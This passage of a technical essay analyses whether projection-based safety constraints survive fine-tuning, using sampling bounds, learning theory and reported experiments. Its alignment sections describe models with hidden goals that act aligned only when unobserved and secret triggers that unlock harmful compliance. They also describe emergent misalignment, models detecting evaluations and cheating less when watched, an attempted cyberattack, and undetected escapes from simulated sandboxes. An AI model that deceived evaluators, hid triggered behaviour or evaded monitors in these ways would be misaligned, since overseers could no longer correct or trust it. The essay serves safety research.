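Each additional direction gives the layer more room to learn but multiplies the leakage by about ten. With a cutoff c, the expected disturbance is at most c‖ΔP‖², so an update with ten times the norm can cause a hundred times the disturbance. This may have contributed to AlphaEdit's decline after thousands of edits.

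In practice, a method computes the eigenvectors from a sample estimate Σ̂. Let e be the largest error in the estimated energy along any direction, which is the operator norm ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖. The bound then becomes (c + e)‖ΔP‖². For well-behaved inputs, e shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so halving e takes about four times as much data.

A constraint estimated from a very small sample may give no protection on new inputs. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and the sample contains 1,000 input vectors, at least 3,096 directions have zero energy in the sample, whatever their true energy. Suppose the true energy is 1 in every direction. An update confined to those 3,096 directions leaves the layer's outputs on the sample unchanged, but on new inputs it does as much damage on average as any other update of the same length.

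The average can also hide rare inputs. Suppose an input of length 1 occurs once in 1,000 cases and points in a direction that no other input uses. The energy there is 0.001, so a cutoff of 0.01 leaves the direction free. An update of length 5 along it has an expected disturbance of only 0.025, but it shifts the output for that input by 5. A sample of 1,000 also has a 37 percent chance of not containing the input.

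### Why a small gap makes the subspace unreliable

The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy among the protected directions and the highest among the free ones. The Davis–Kahan theorem (1970) bounds the angle between the true subspace and the estimated one. The bound is proportional to the size of the error and inversely proportional to the gap (*Spectral Methods for Data Science*, 2020).

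The usual form of the theorem measures the gap between true and estimated eigenvalues, which is awkward to check. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that needs only the true eigenvalues. For a single direction, it is

sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖/gap.

In two dimensions, the rotation has an exact formula. Suppose both energies are estimated correctly, but the estimate contains a spurious correlation of 0.01 between the two directions. The estimated directions are then rotated from the true ones by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 0.02/gap. The last column of the table shows how much the expected disturbance rises when an update of length 1 follows the estimated low-energy direction instead of the true one.

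| Gap | Angle | sin θ | Bound on sin θ | Extra disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.0010 |
| 0.02 | 22.5° | 0.38 | 1 | 0.0029 |
| 0.002 | 42.1° | 0.67 | 10 | 0.0009 |

At a gap of 0.002, the estimated directions lie almost halfway between the true ones, and the bound gives no information because a sine can't exceed 1. If the true energies are 3 and 1 but the estimates are 1.99 and 2, the method protects the completely wrong direction, even though the error is only slightly more than half the gap. Yu and colleagues use a similar example to show that the constant in their bound can't be improved.

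Even when the angle is large, a null-space method that confuses directions with a small gap adds little extra disturbance on average, because those directions carry almost the same energy. The angle matters more when a method relies on what a direction represents. For instance, if one direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and another reflects prompt length, an estimate that mixes them protects neither properly.

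The classical bound can be too pessimistic because it uses only the size of the error. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) also accounts for how the error interacts with the true eigenvectors, and gives a tighter bound when the two are uncorrelated. In the two-dimensional example, only the spurious correlation rotates the directions, and an error in the energies alone would have no effect unless it reversed their order.

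### The scenario approach

A method that caps the loss on stored examples can produce a model that meets the cap on all of them but exceeds it on new ones. For convex problems, the scenario approach analyzes how often this happens. It draws N constraints at random and finds the best point that satisfies all of them. The probability that this point breaks a newly drawn constraint is called its violation.

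Calafiore and Campi studied such randomized solutions in *Uncertain convex programs* (2005). *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, by Campi and Garatti, gives the sharpest general bound. The bound depends on support constraints, the constraints whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them.

A short argument then bounds the expected violation. Draw N + 1 constraints and set the last one aside. If the solution for the other N violates it, adding it back changes the solution, so it is a support constraint of the full problem. At most d of the N + 1 constraints are support constraints, and each constraint is equally likely to be the one set aside. The expected violation is therefore at most

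d/(N + 1).

With ten variables and 999 samples, this is 1 percent. The violation in a particular run can be higher. Campi and Garatti prove that it exceeds ε with probability at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. For d = 10 and N = 999, the violation can exceed 1 percent in up to about 46 percent of runs, but it exceeds 2 percent in at most about 0.5 percent of them. To keep it below 1 percent with a confidence of 99.999 percent takes 2,942 samples.

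In one example, a program finds the strip of smallest vertical width that contains all 1,650 random points in the plane. The problem has three variables: the slope, height and width of the strip. With 99.999 percent confidence, the strip contains at least 99 percent of the distribution that generated the points. This holds for any distribution with a density.

The bound is far less useful for neural networks. If fine-tuning adjusts ten million weights, keeping the expected violation to 1 percent requires about a billion safety examples. The constraint sets are also not convex, so even that many examples don't guarantee it.

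For nonconvex problems, the number of constraints that determine the solution can be as large as the number of samples, N. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* that a developer then can't choose a sufficient sample size in advance. Scenario theory can bound the probability of violating the constraint after the problem is solved, using the size of the smallest set of samples that would produce the same solution. With 1,000 samples, the bound is about 2.2 percent at 95 percent confidence if ten of them are enough, but 100 percent if all of them are necessary.

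Finding such a set is the hard part, as *Scen-Opt* (2026), a paper on a software toolbox for convex scenario problems, also notes. In a nonconvex problem, removing a sample can change the solution even if the solution satisfied that sample's constraint with room to spare. A developer might therefore have to remove the safety examples one at a time and retrain the model after each removal. The theory also assumes that training finds the best allowed weights, which nobody can verify for a language model.

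Gallo and colleagues avoid these difficulties for constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b, where the data affect only the limits b and not the function g. If there are q limits, at most q samples matter, however many variables there are. The bound then covers any allowed solution, not only the best one. They apply this to deciding which power plants to run when demand is uncertain. Safety examples don't fit this form, because each prompt has its own loss function.

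### Complexity instead of the number of weights

Learning theory replaces the number of variables with a measure of what a class of models can do. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. It can differ greatly from the number of weights. For example, models that classify x by the sign of sin(wx) have one weight but an infinite VC dimension.

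Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend this theory to constraints. They require a learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that comes within ε of the best allowed objective and exceeds each cap on an average loss by at most ε. For a cap that applies to every case, the model may break it on at most a fraction ε of cases. If the losses are bounded and the VC dimension is D, the number of samples needed from each distribution is of order

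(D + log(1/δ))/ε².

The guarantee for average losses relies on uniform convergence, which means that the sample average is close to the true average for every model in the class at once. So whichever model training selects, if its average loss on the sample is within the cap, its true average loss exceeds the cap by at most a small amount.

This generality requires many more samples. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an explicit version of the bound. For losses between 0 and 1 and a VC dimension of ten, it takes about 1.5 million samples to reach an error of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. For a convex problem with ten variables, the scenario approach needs about 1,600 samples to keep the violation below 1 percent with the same confidence. The VC dimension of ordinary ReLU networks is also at least roughly proportional to the number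 of weights, so using it in place of the number of weights doesn't make the bound practical for large models. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model class can fit random signs on typical data, can be much smaller if training keeps the weights within a limited range.

The 2020 theorem also states that the best model under the sampled constraints comes close to the true optimum. Chamon and colleagues later found a counterexample with two candidate models. The better one lies on the boundary of two constraints, so a positive sampling error makes it violate one and a negative error makes it violate the other. The sampled problem therefore excludes the better model with probability one, however many samples are drawn, and leaves only the other model, whose loss is twice as high.

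Even with good estimates, finding the best network that satisfies the constraints is usually too hard. Both papers therefore analyze training with multipliers. The 2020 result assumes that the losses are convex in the model's outputs, that the network can approximate every function in a convex class to within ν, and that some setting of the weights satisfies all the constraints with room to spare. The objective may then miss the optimum by an additional

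(1 + sum of the multipliers) × Mν,

where M limits how fast the losses change with the outputs. If M = 1, ν = 0.01 and the multipliers sum to 9, this is 0.1, and more data does not reduce it. The 2021 result also covers nonconvex losses in classification, under conditions on the data and on the class of functions.

Even when the optimal value is guaranteed to be accurate, the model may violate the constraints. In the earlier example with the new loss −w and the limit w ≤ 1, the correct multiplier is 1. The Lagrangian is then −w + (w − 1) = −1 for every w, so even weights far beyond the limit attain the correct optimal value. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) therefore also bounds how far the models that minimize the Lagrangian can violate the constraints.

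Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, remove the permanent error for kernel models by letting the model class grow with the sample size, so the estimated optimal value converges to the true one. Whether the trained model also satisfies the constraints in the limit depends on a property of the problem that they call the closure-realization gap. With further assumptions, the violation vanishes if this gap is zero. Otherwise, an error of that size can remain. They also prove that no fixed sample size is enough for every distribution when the class is this rich, even without constraints.

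### Rare cases that determine the answer

A constraint that must hold in every case can require much more data than one that may fail in a few. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) illustrates this with a single variable θ. The goal is to minimize (θ − 1)² while keeping θ no greater than any x that can occur between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the correct answer is θ = 0. When the constraint is enforced only on a sample, the solution is instead the smallest x in that sample.

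How close θ comes to 0 depends on how often small values occur. Suppose the probability of a value below x is x¹⁰. With 1,000 samples, θ is typically about 0.48, and the objective is 0.27 instead of 1. Only about 0.07 percent of new cases violate the constraint, so the scenario bound of 1/1,001 on the expected violation does not reveal that the solution is this far off. Reducing θ to 0.1 would typically take about seven billion samples.

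Boero and colleagues give every case its own multiplier, equal to its effect on the optimum divided by its probability. The multiplier is therefore large for cases that strongly affect the optimum but rarely appear in a sample. They limit the resulting error by capping the multipliers, which is equivalent to relaxing the constraint on a few cases and adding a penalty for doing so. In a curve-fitting example, this produced a smoother curve that generalized better. In safety training, however, the relaxed cases could be the rare requests for which a harmful answer would do the most damage.

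### Selection against the estimated boundary

An unbiased estimate of the safety loss is correct on average for a model chosen in advance. But training optimizes the weights to improve task performance as much as the estimated constraint allows, so it tends to end at weights where the estimate is too low.

Suppose raising either of two weights improves a model equally. Each unit of either weight actually adds 1 to the safety loss, and the total increase may not exceed 1. We estimate from a sample that the increases per unit are 0.8 and 1.2, which is correct on average. Training then raises only the weight with the lower estimate, by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the safety loss increases by 25 percent more than the limit allows.

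More weights make this worse. With 1,000 weights and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate is typically about 0.68, and the true safety loss reaches about 1.5. With a million weights, the loss reaches about 1.9. Four times as much data would halve the errors and reduce the loss for 1,000 weights to about 1.2.

Certifying the model therefore requires either fresh data or, if we reuse the data that shaped it, a correction for selection. With 300 new cases and no failures, the test from the first section gives an upper limit of 0.99 percent on the failure rate, since (1 − 0.0099)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With one failure, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

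Using the same test to choose among several models makes a pass weaker evidence. If 100 models each fail on 1 percent of cases, independently, the chance that at least one passes all 300 test cases is 99 percent. Keeping 95 percent confidence in whichever model passes takes 757 cases. For a million models it takes 1,673, because the required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

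Training on the test cases amounts to choosing among far more models. Ten million 16-bit weights have 2 to the power of 160 million possible settings, and for that many the same calculation gives a requirement of about 11 billion cases. The number actually needed may be far lower, because training explores only a tiny part of these settings, but finding it would take a better measure of complexity.

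The limit of 0.99 percent also applies only to the distribution that produced the 300 cases. A limit estimated from English prompts does not cover prompts in another language or prompts that an attacker has optimized. If the judge misses a fifth of the unsafe answers, the limit rises to about 1.2 percent.

### Which safe examples to store

A developer can choose the protected sample deliberately instead of at random. In the SPARD experiments, Chen and colleagues tested whether safe examples work better when they resemble the fine-tuning data, a mixture of math problems and harmful BeaverTails examples. For each safe example, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of that example and of the closest example in the mixture.

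Attack success was 68.8 percent with the least similar safe examples. It fell to 11.4 percent as the average similarity increased, but rose to 16.6 percent when the average reached about 0.94. Chen and colleagues attribute this rise to redundancy, because very similar examples cover only a few kinds of harmful request. In projection, examples with nearly parallel gradients define nearly the same half-space, so storing more of them adds little protection.

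SPARD therefore selects examples that are both relevant and varied. It measures each example's relevance by its similarity to the fine-tuning data. To score a set, it raises each example's relevance to a power and multiplies the results by the determinant of a matrix of similarities within the set. For two examples with similarity s, this determinant is 1 − s². With SPARD's settings, two examples with a relevance of 0.95 and s = 0.95 score 0.95¹⁶ × 0.0975 ≈ 0.04. Two with a relevance of 0.9 and s = 0.5 score 0.9¹⁶ × 0.75 ≈ 0.14, so the more varied pair scores higher. SPARD builds the set by adding one example at a time.

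The table shows average attack success on Qwen-2.5-7B over four harmful datasets.

| Selection of safe examples | Attack success | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.9% | 85.1% |
| Most similar to the fine-tuning data | 16.5% | 85.7% |
| Relevant and varied | 9.5% | 85.8% |

The large fall from 68.8 percent overstates the benefit of careful selection, because that starting figure comes from examples chosen to be unsuitable. Under the same BeaverTails attack, random selection from a somewhat wider pool already lowered the figure to 15.8 percent. One reason may be that 69 percent of the pool had a similarity above 0.9.

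Some of the safe and harmful examples came from the same dataset, LatHarmful, which pairs each request with a harmful and a harmless answer. A stored safe example could therefore contain the same request that the attack used, and the similarity score may have worked partly by finding safe answers to the attacker's own prompts. A developer facing an unfamiliar attack may not have such examples.

The scenario bound also cannot be applied directly to deliberately selected samples, because it assumes independent draws from the distribution of interest. A developer can still use selected examples to correct the training, then test the finished model on a separate random sample.

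### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add a margin m, so that training must keep the sample loss below τ − m instead of τ. For a single model fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.077 gives 95 percent confidence that the expected loss is below τ with 250 examples, and 0.012 is enough with 10,000. With SPARD's threshold of 0.2, the larger margin would take up more than a third of the permitted loss. A model selected by training needs an even larger margin. If the margin is too large, no weights satisfy all the constraints, and alternating projections move back and forth between sets that do not meet.

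Chamon and colleagues consider the opposite adjustment, loosening the sampled constraints so that they don't exclude the best allowed model. This would solve the problem in their two-model example, but it also admits models that violate the true constraints. Where safety comes first, a developer would normally tighten the constraint and accept worse task performance.

Fresh samples avoid the selection problem but use up data. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints during training and adjusts the training based on the results. To be 95 percent confident overall that no passing checkpoint fails on more than 1 percent of cases, the developer needs about 600 new cases per test, or 12,000 in total. The developer can also use fresh inputs to measure the leakage of an estimated subspace directly. The average of ‖ΔPx‖² over inputs not used to compute P estimates the expected disturbance, regardless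 of the spectral gap.

Re-estimating the constraint during training helps when the layer inputs or gradients change with the weights. It requires extra passes through the protected sample, and reusing the same examples does not remove the sampling error. The method must also keep the original model's outputs as its target. If it takes its targets from a model already damaged by training, it will protect the damaged behavior.

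A robust set requires the constraint to hold for every plausible value of the estimated quantity, as confidence sets do for policies. In the example with two weights, adding 0.2 to each estimate of the safety loss per unit increase gives 1.0 and 1.4. Training then raises the weight with the lower estimate by 1 and meets the true limit exactly. If the original estimate of 0.8 had been correct, this allowance would have given up a fifth of the possible improvement. The allowance also has to grow with the number of weights. With 1,000 weights and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, an allowance of 0.2 still leaves the true safety loss at about 1.14, above the limit of 1. Covering all 1,000 errors at once with 95 percent confidence takes an allowance of about 0.39.

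## What preserved constraints can and cannot do for alignment

Suppose a fresh test shows, with high confidence, that a model refuses harmful requests as often after fine-tuning as before. To conclude that the model is still aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend, we must also assume that it was aligned to begin with, that its untested behavior has not changed, that it behaves in use as it does in tests, and that nobody will retrain it without the constraint.

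### The case for constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that training should impose a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint rather than as a penalty with a fixed weight. A constraint sets an explicit level that the model must reach, so other people can check and contest it. Relaxing the requirement means changing that number openly, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning.

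Ramirez and colleagues also show that a stated level is easier to reach with a multiplier than with a penalty. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried brought the average to within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 succeeded. Accuracy was 84 percent with the multiplier and 74 percent with the penalty that came closest to the target.

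A second argument is that safety and usefulness should be measured separately, because a single score lets a gain in one hide a loss in the other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this, and counts an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, human evaluators found the model both more helpful and less harmful. Dai and colleagues first limited the harm score of every answer, but switched to limiting the average because they could not guarantee the safety of every possible answer. *RAD*, a later method described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead.

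A developer can also test a stated limit after every update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) splits the prompts into two parts. The algorithm trains the model on the first part with a cost limit stricter than the real one, then uses the second to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound exceeds the real limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

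The guarantee in this method comes from the test. A model trained any other way would have the same guarantee if it passed, as long as its training had not used the test prompts. The strict limit during training only makes passing more likely. As in Safe RLHF, the guarantee is no more reliable than the learned cost model.

### Preserving faults

A method that takes the original model's outputs as its target also preserves their faults. Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint, for example, kept the share of harmful answers near the high level that a poor safety dataset had caused.

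Some faults don't appear in standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. After they trained it further on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, misaligned answers to the standard test questions almost disappeared. But when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data, 0.41 percent of answers were still misaligned. A developer who adopted this model as the reference and protected its answers to the standard questions would have no reason to notice the remaining fault.

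The extreme case is a model with a hidden bad goal that it pursues only when it expects nobody to notice. Otherwise, it answers exactly as an aligned model would. The two models have the same outputs and loss on the protected sample, so if the aligned model satisfies a constraint on those outputs, so does the misaligned one. Projection then leaves that model unchanged because it is already in the constraint set.

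Enlarging the sample can even make a fault permanent. Suppose a layer has the weights (1, −2) and the model refuses when the output is positive. An ordinary harmful prompt has the input (1, 0), which gives 1, so the model refuses. A harmful prompt with a secret trigger has the input (1, 1), which gives −1, so the model complies. If only the first input is in the sample, later safety training can still repair the fault by raising the second weight. If both are in the sample and the method preserves their original outputs, both weights are fixed and training can't repair the fault. A cap on the loss for correct refusals would allow the repair, but somebody has to know about the trigger to include the prompt that contains it.

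Defenders of constraints can reply that a separate assessment establishes whether the starting model is aligned, and that preservation is meant to carry that assessment forward so the developer can concentrate on what has changed. Developers already reason this way to some extent. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the alignment section of an Anthropic system card, a document on a new model's tests and risks, under the heading "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta". The reply is sound, but any error in the first assessment also carries forward.

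### Changes outside the sample

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior almost everywhere, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security holes the users had not asked for. Afterwards the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. On eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o.

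The study included two control models. One learned to write secure code for the same requests, and the other learned to write the same insecure code for users who said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so training on insecure code was not enough by itself to cause the effect.

The same effect occurs with other training data and in other models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two from the open Qwen series.

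Protecting a sample of harmless conversations can hide the change without preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful and harmless chat data in different proportions, then asked the eight questions in two formats. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code | Format of question | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Standard | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
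| 20% | Answer as Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Standard | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 90% | Answer as Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The trigger can also be a topic rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

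Mixing in chat data amounts to a fixed penalty, so these experiments do not test projection directly. But projection has a similar weakness. For the model to learn the coding task, projection must leave free some of the directions that coding inputs use. A safety question posed as a coding task may use the same directions, in which case the protection would not cover it.

The best reply is that developers know what they are training on, so they can rewrite every safety question in the format of the new data and add these versions to the protected sample and the tests. This would have exposed the failures in the table. The chat data was also useful, since Dubiński and colleagues found that such measures often reduce misalignment even when the trigger is present.

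Some triggers are harder to anticipate. In another experiment, 90 training examples matched details of Hitler's biography. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts to keep GPT-4.1 from taking on Hitler's persona in ordinary use. This usually worked when the test had no system prompt. But the persona came back in a substantial share of answers when the system prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

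### When models recognize tests

Statistical bounds on a failure rate assume that test cases come from the same distribution as real use. If a model can recognize a test and behaves differently in it, this assumption fails even when the test uses the same questions that real users ask.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not measure how often the model decided that it was, or how often it changed its behavior as a result.

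Another measurement comes closer to behavior. Anthropic scored transcripts of its own audits with tools that read a model's internal states. Awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report the direction or size of the change in behavior.

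peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the change in one environment that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 percent. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment chosen because it was likely to show an effect.

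These numbers illustrate the sampling problem. Suppose a model fails in 7 percent of the cases it takes for tests and in 34 percent of the others. If it recognizes 90 percent of test cases and never mistakes real use for a test, the measured failure rate is

0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34 = 9.7 percent,

while the rate in use is 34 percent. More test cases of the same kind would only make the estimate of 9.7 percent more precise. A constraint with a limit of 10 percent would accept the model.

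A model can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Good behavior is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

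More realistic tests are the most promising remedy. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company. The models they tested were close to chance at telling the simulated transcripts from records of real coding work, but these were older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, expected to learn little about the alignment of the later Opus 4.6 without substantial further experiments.

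A developer can also measure the difference directly by running the same cases with and without signs of a test, and can then set a limit on that difference. The limit covers only the signs the developer thought to vary.

### Training that the developer does not control

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's servers, the developer runs the training and can project every step. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can train it with ordinary software and leave out the projection. For example, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service, where OpenAI could have imposed a constraint. It also fine-tuned Qwen, whose developer could not have imposed one because the weights are public.

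This matters even when users intend no harm, since Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals using only harmless examples. A malicious user can go further and train the model to increase the safety loss.

The developer can still help well-meaning users by publishing the protected sample, the threshold and the test along with the weights. It can also release weights that lie well inside the constraint set, so that it takes more training to leave the set. In the *LoX* experiments, training on arithmetic did much less damage to a model that had first been trained on more alignment examples. A larger margin makes accidental damage less likely, but a determined user can keep training until the margin is gone.

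### Do safe and capable behavior share a common set?

Safety and ability can be preserved together only if a single model can meet the thresholds for both, a condition called joint realizability. Finding one such model proves this for the sampled constraints, as Niu and colleagues did with a Qwen model for arithmetic and harmful requests. It does not prove that safety is compatible with every other ability, or that a model can meet both thresholds on prompts outside the sample.

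Whether a common set exists also depends on what the thresholds require. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, Dai and colleagues rate a detailed answer as more helpful and a refusal as less harmful. If "capable" means giving a full answer to every request, no model can be both safe and capable. This conflict disappears if the ability threshold covers only harmless requests.

A measured trade-off between safety and ability shows only that one method, from one starting point, improved safety at the expense of some ability. Another method may lose less ability, as several projection methods did during safety training. Even if no method can avoid the trade-off, some models can still meet both the safety and ability thresholds, as long as those thresholds leave enough room.

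A one-variable problem from Ramirez and colleagues shows how a search can miss the common set. Let x lie between 0 and π/2, with cos x as the loss of ability and sin x as the harm. Lowering one always raises the other. With a fixed penalty c, training minimizes cos x + c sin x, and the result is always at one end of the range:

| Setting | Loss of ability | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty c below 1 | 0 | 1 |
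| Penalty c above 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x = π/6 | 0.87 | 0.5 |

Suppose the loss of ability may be at most 0.9 and the harm at most 0.5. A developer who tried every penalty would find only models that break one of the limits. The developer might conclude that the limits are incompatible, although x = π/6 meets both. Ramirez and colleagues recovered such points with a multiplier, but they had to damp its updates to make it converge.

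Showing that no common point exists is harder. Ramirez and colleagues write that a multiplier that keeps growing often means the constraint is impossible to satisfy. It can also mean that training is only temporarily stuck, as in the earlier Douglas–Rachford example.

### Use in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form and argues from numbered claims, for example that severe unknown misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. One supporting claim relies on experience with earlier models.

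A projection guarantee fits most naturally into an argument of that kind, where a developer wants to apply what it learned about one model to its successor. The guarantee supports a claim about the update, such as "this training did not change the protected layers' outputs on the stored inputs". With a first-order method, even that claim needs a measurement after training. The other parts of the argument need different evidence:

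| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The starting model was acceptable | An audit that also looks for hidden goals and triggers |
| The update kept failures on new cases below the limit | A test on fresh cases, with a confidence bound |
| The test reflects real use | Realistic cases, and comparisons with and without signs of a test |
| Untested behavior did not become dangerous | Broad tests that include cues from the new training data |
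| Remaining failures would do limited harm | Tests of dangerous abilities, monitoring and containment |
| Nobody will remove the protection | Control over the weights and over further training |

Tests of dangerous abilities can support a safety argument that doesn't depend on the model's goals. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* proposes tests of whether a model understands its situation and can get around oversight. A model that fails them is very unlikely to be able to deceive its developers during deployment. Projection can't supply this evidence, because a model can gain new abilities while every protected output stays the same.

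Monitoring can catch some of the failures that remain, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected. In one AISI test, according to 凤凰网, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox in 64 percent of runs. It escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the remaining runs, or about 16 percent of all runs. If later training removed the refusals and nothing else changed, undetected escapes would rise to 45 percent of all runs. A constraint that preserved the refusals would prevent this increase, but reducing the 16 percent would take better monitoring, stronger containment or safer behavior to begin with.

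The limit should be set relative to a fixed level, not the previous model. If each update may raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, 20 updates may raise it by 2 points, even though each one passed. The limit also needs a margin for what the tests may have missed. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires safety margins that account for the limits of risk assessments, and describes models' awareness of being evaluated as a challenge for such assessments.

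A safety case must also cover what happens when an update fails its test. Chittepu and colleagues treat "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome by definition and leave the next step to the developer, who may go back to the earlier model. Going back to it is safe only if it is still acceptable, and it can stop being acceptable as users find new ways to misuse it.
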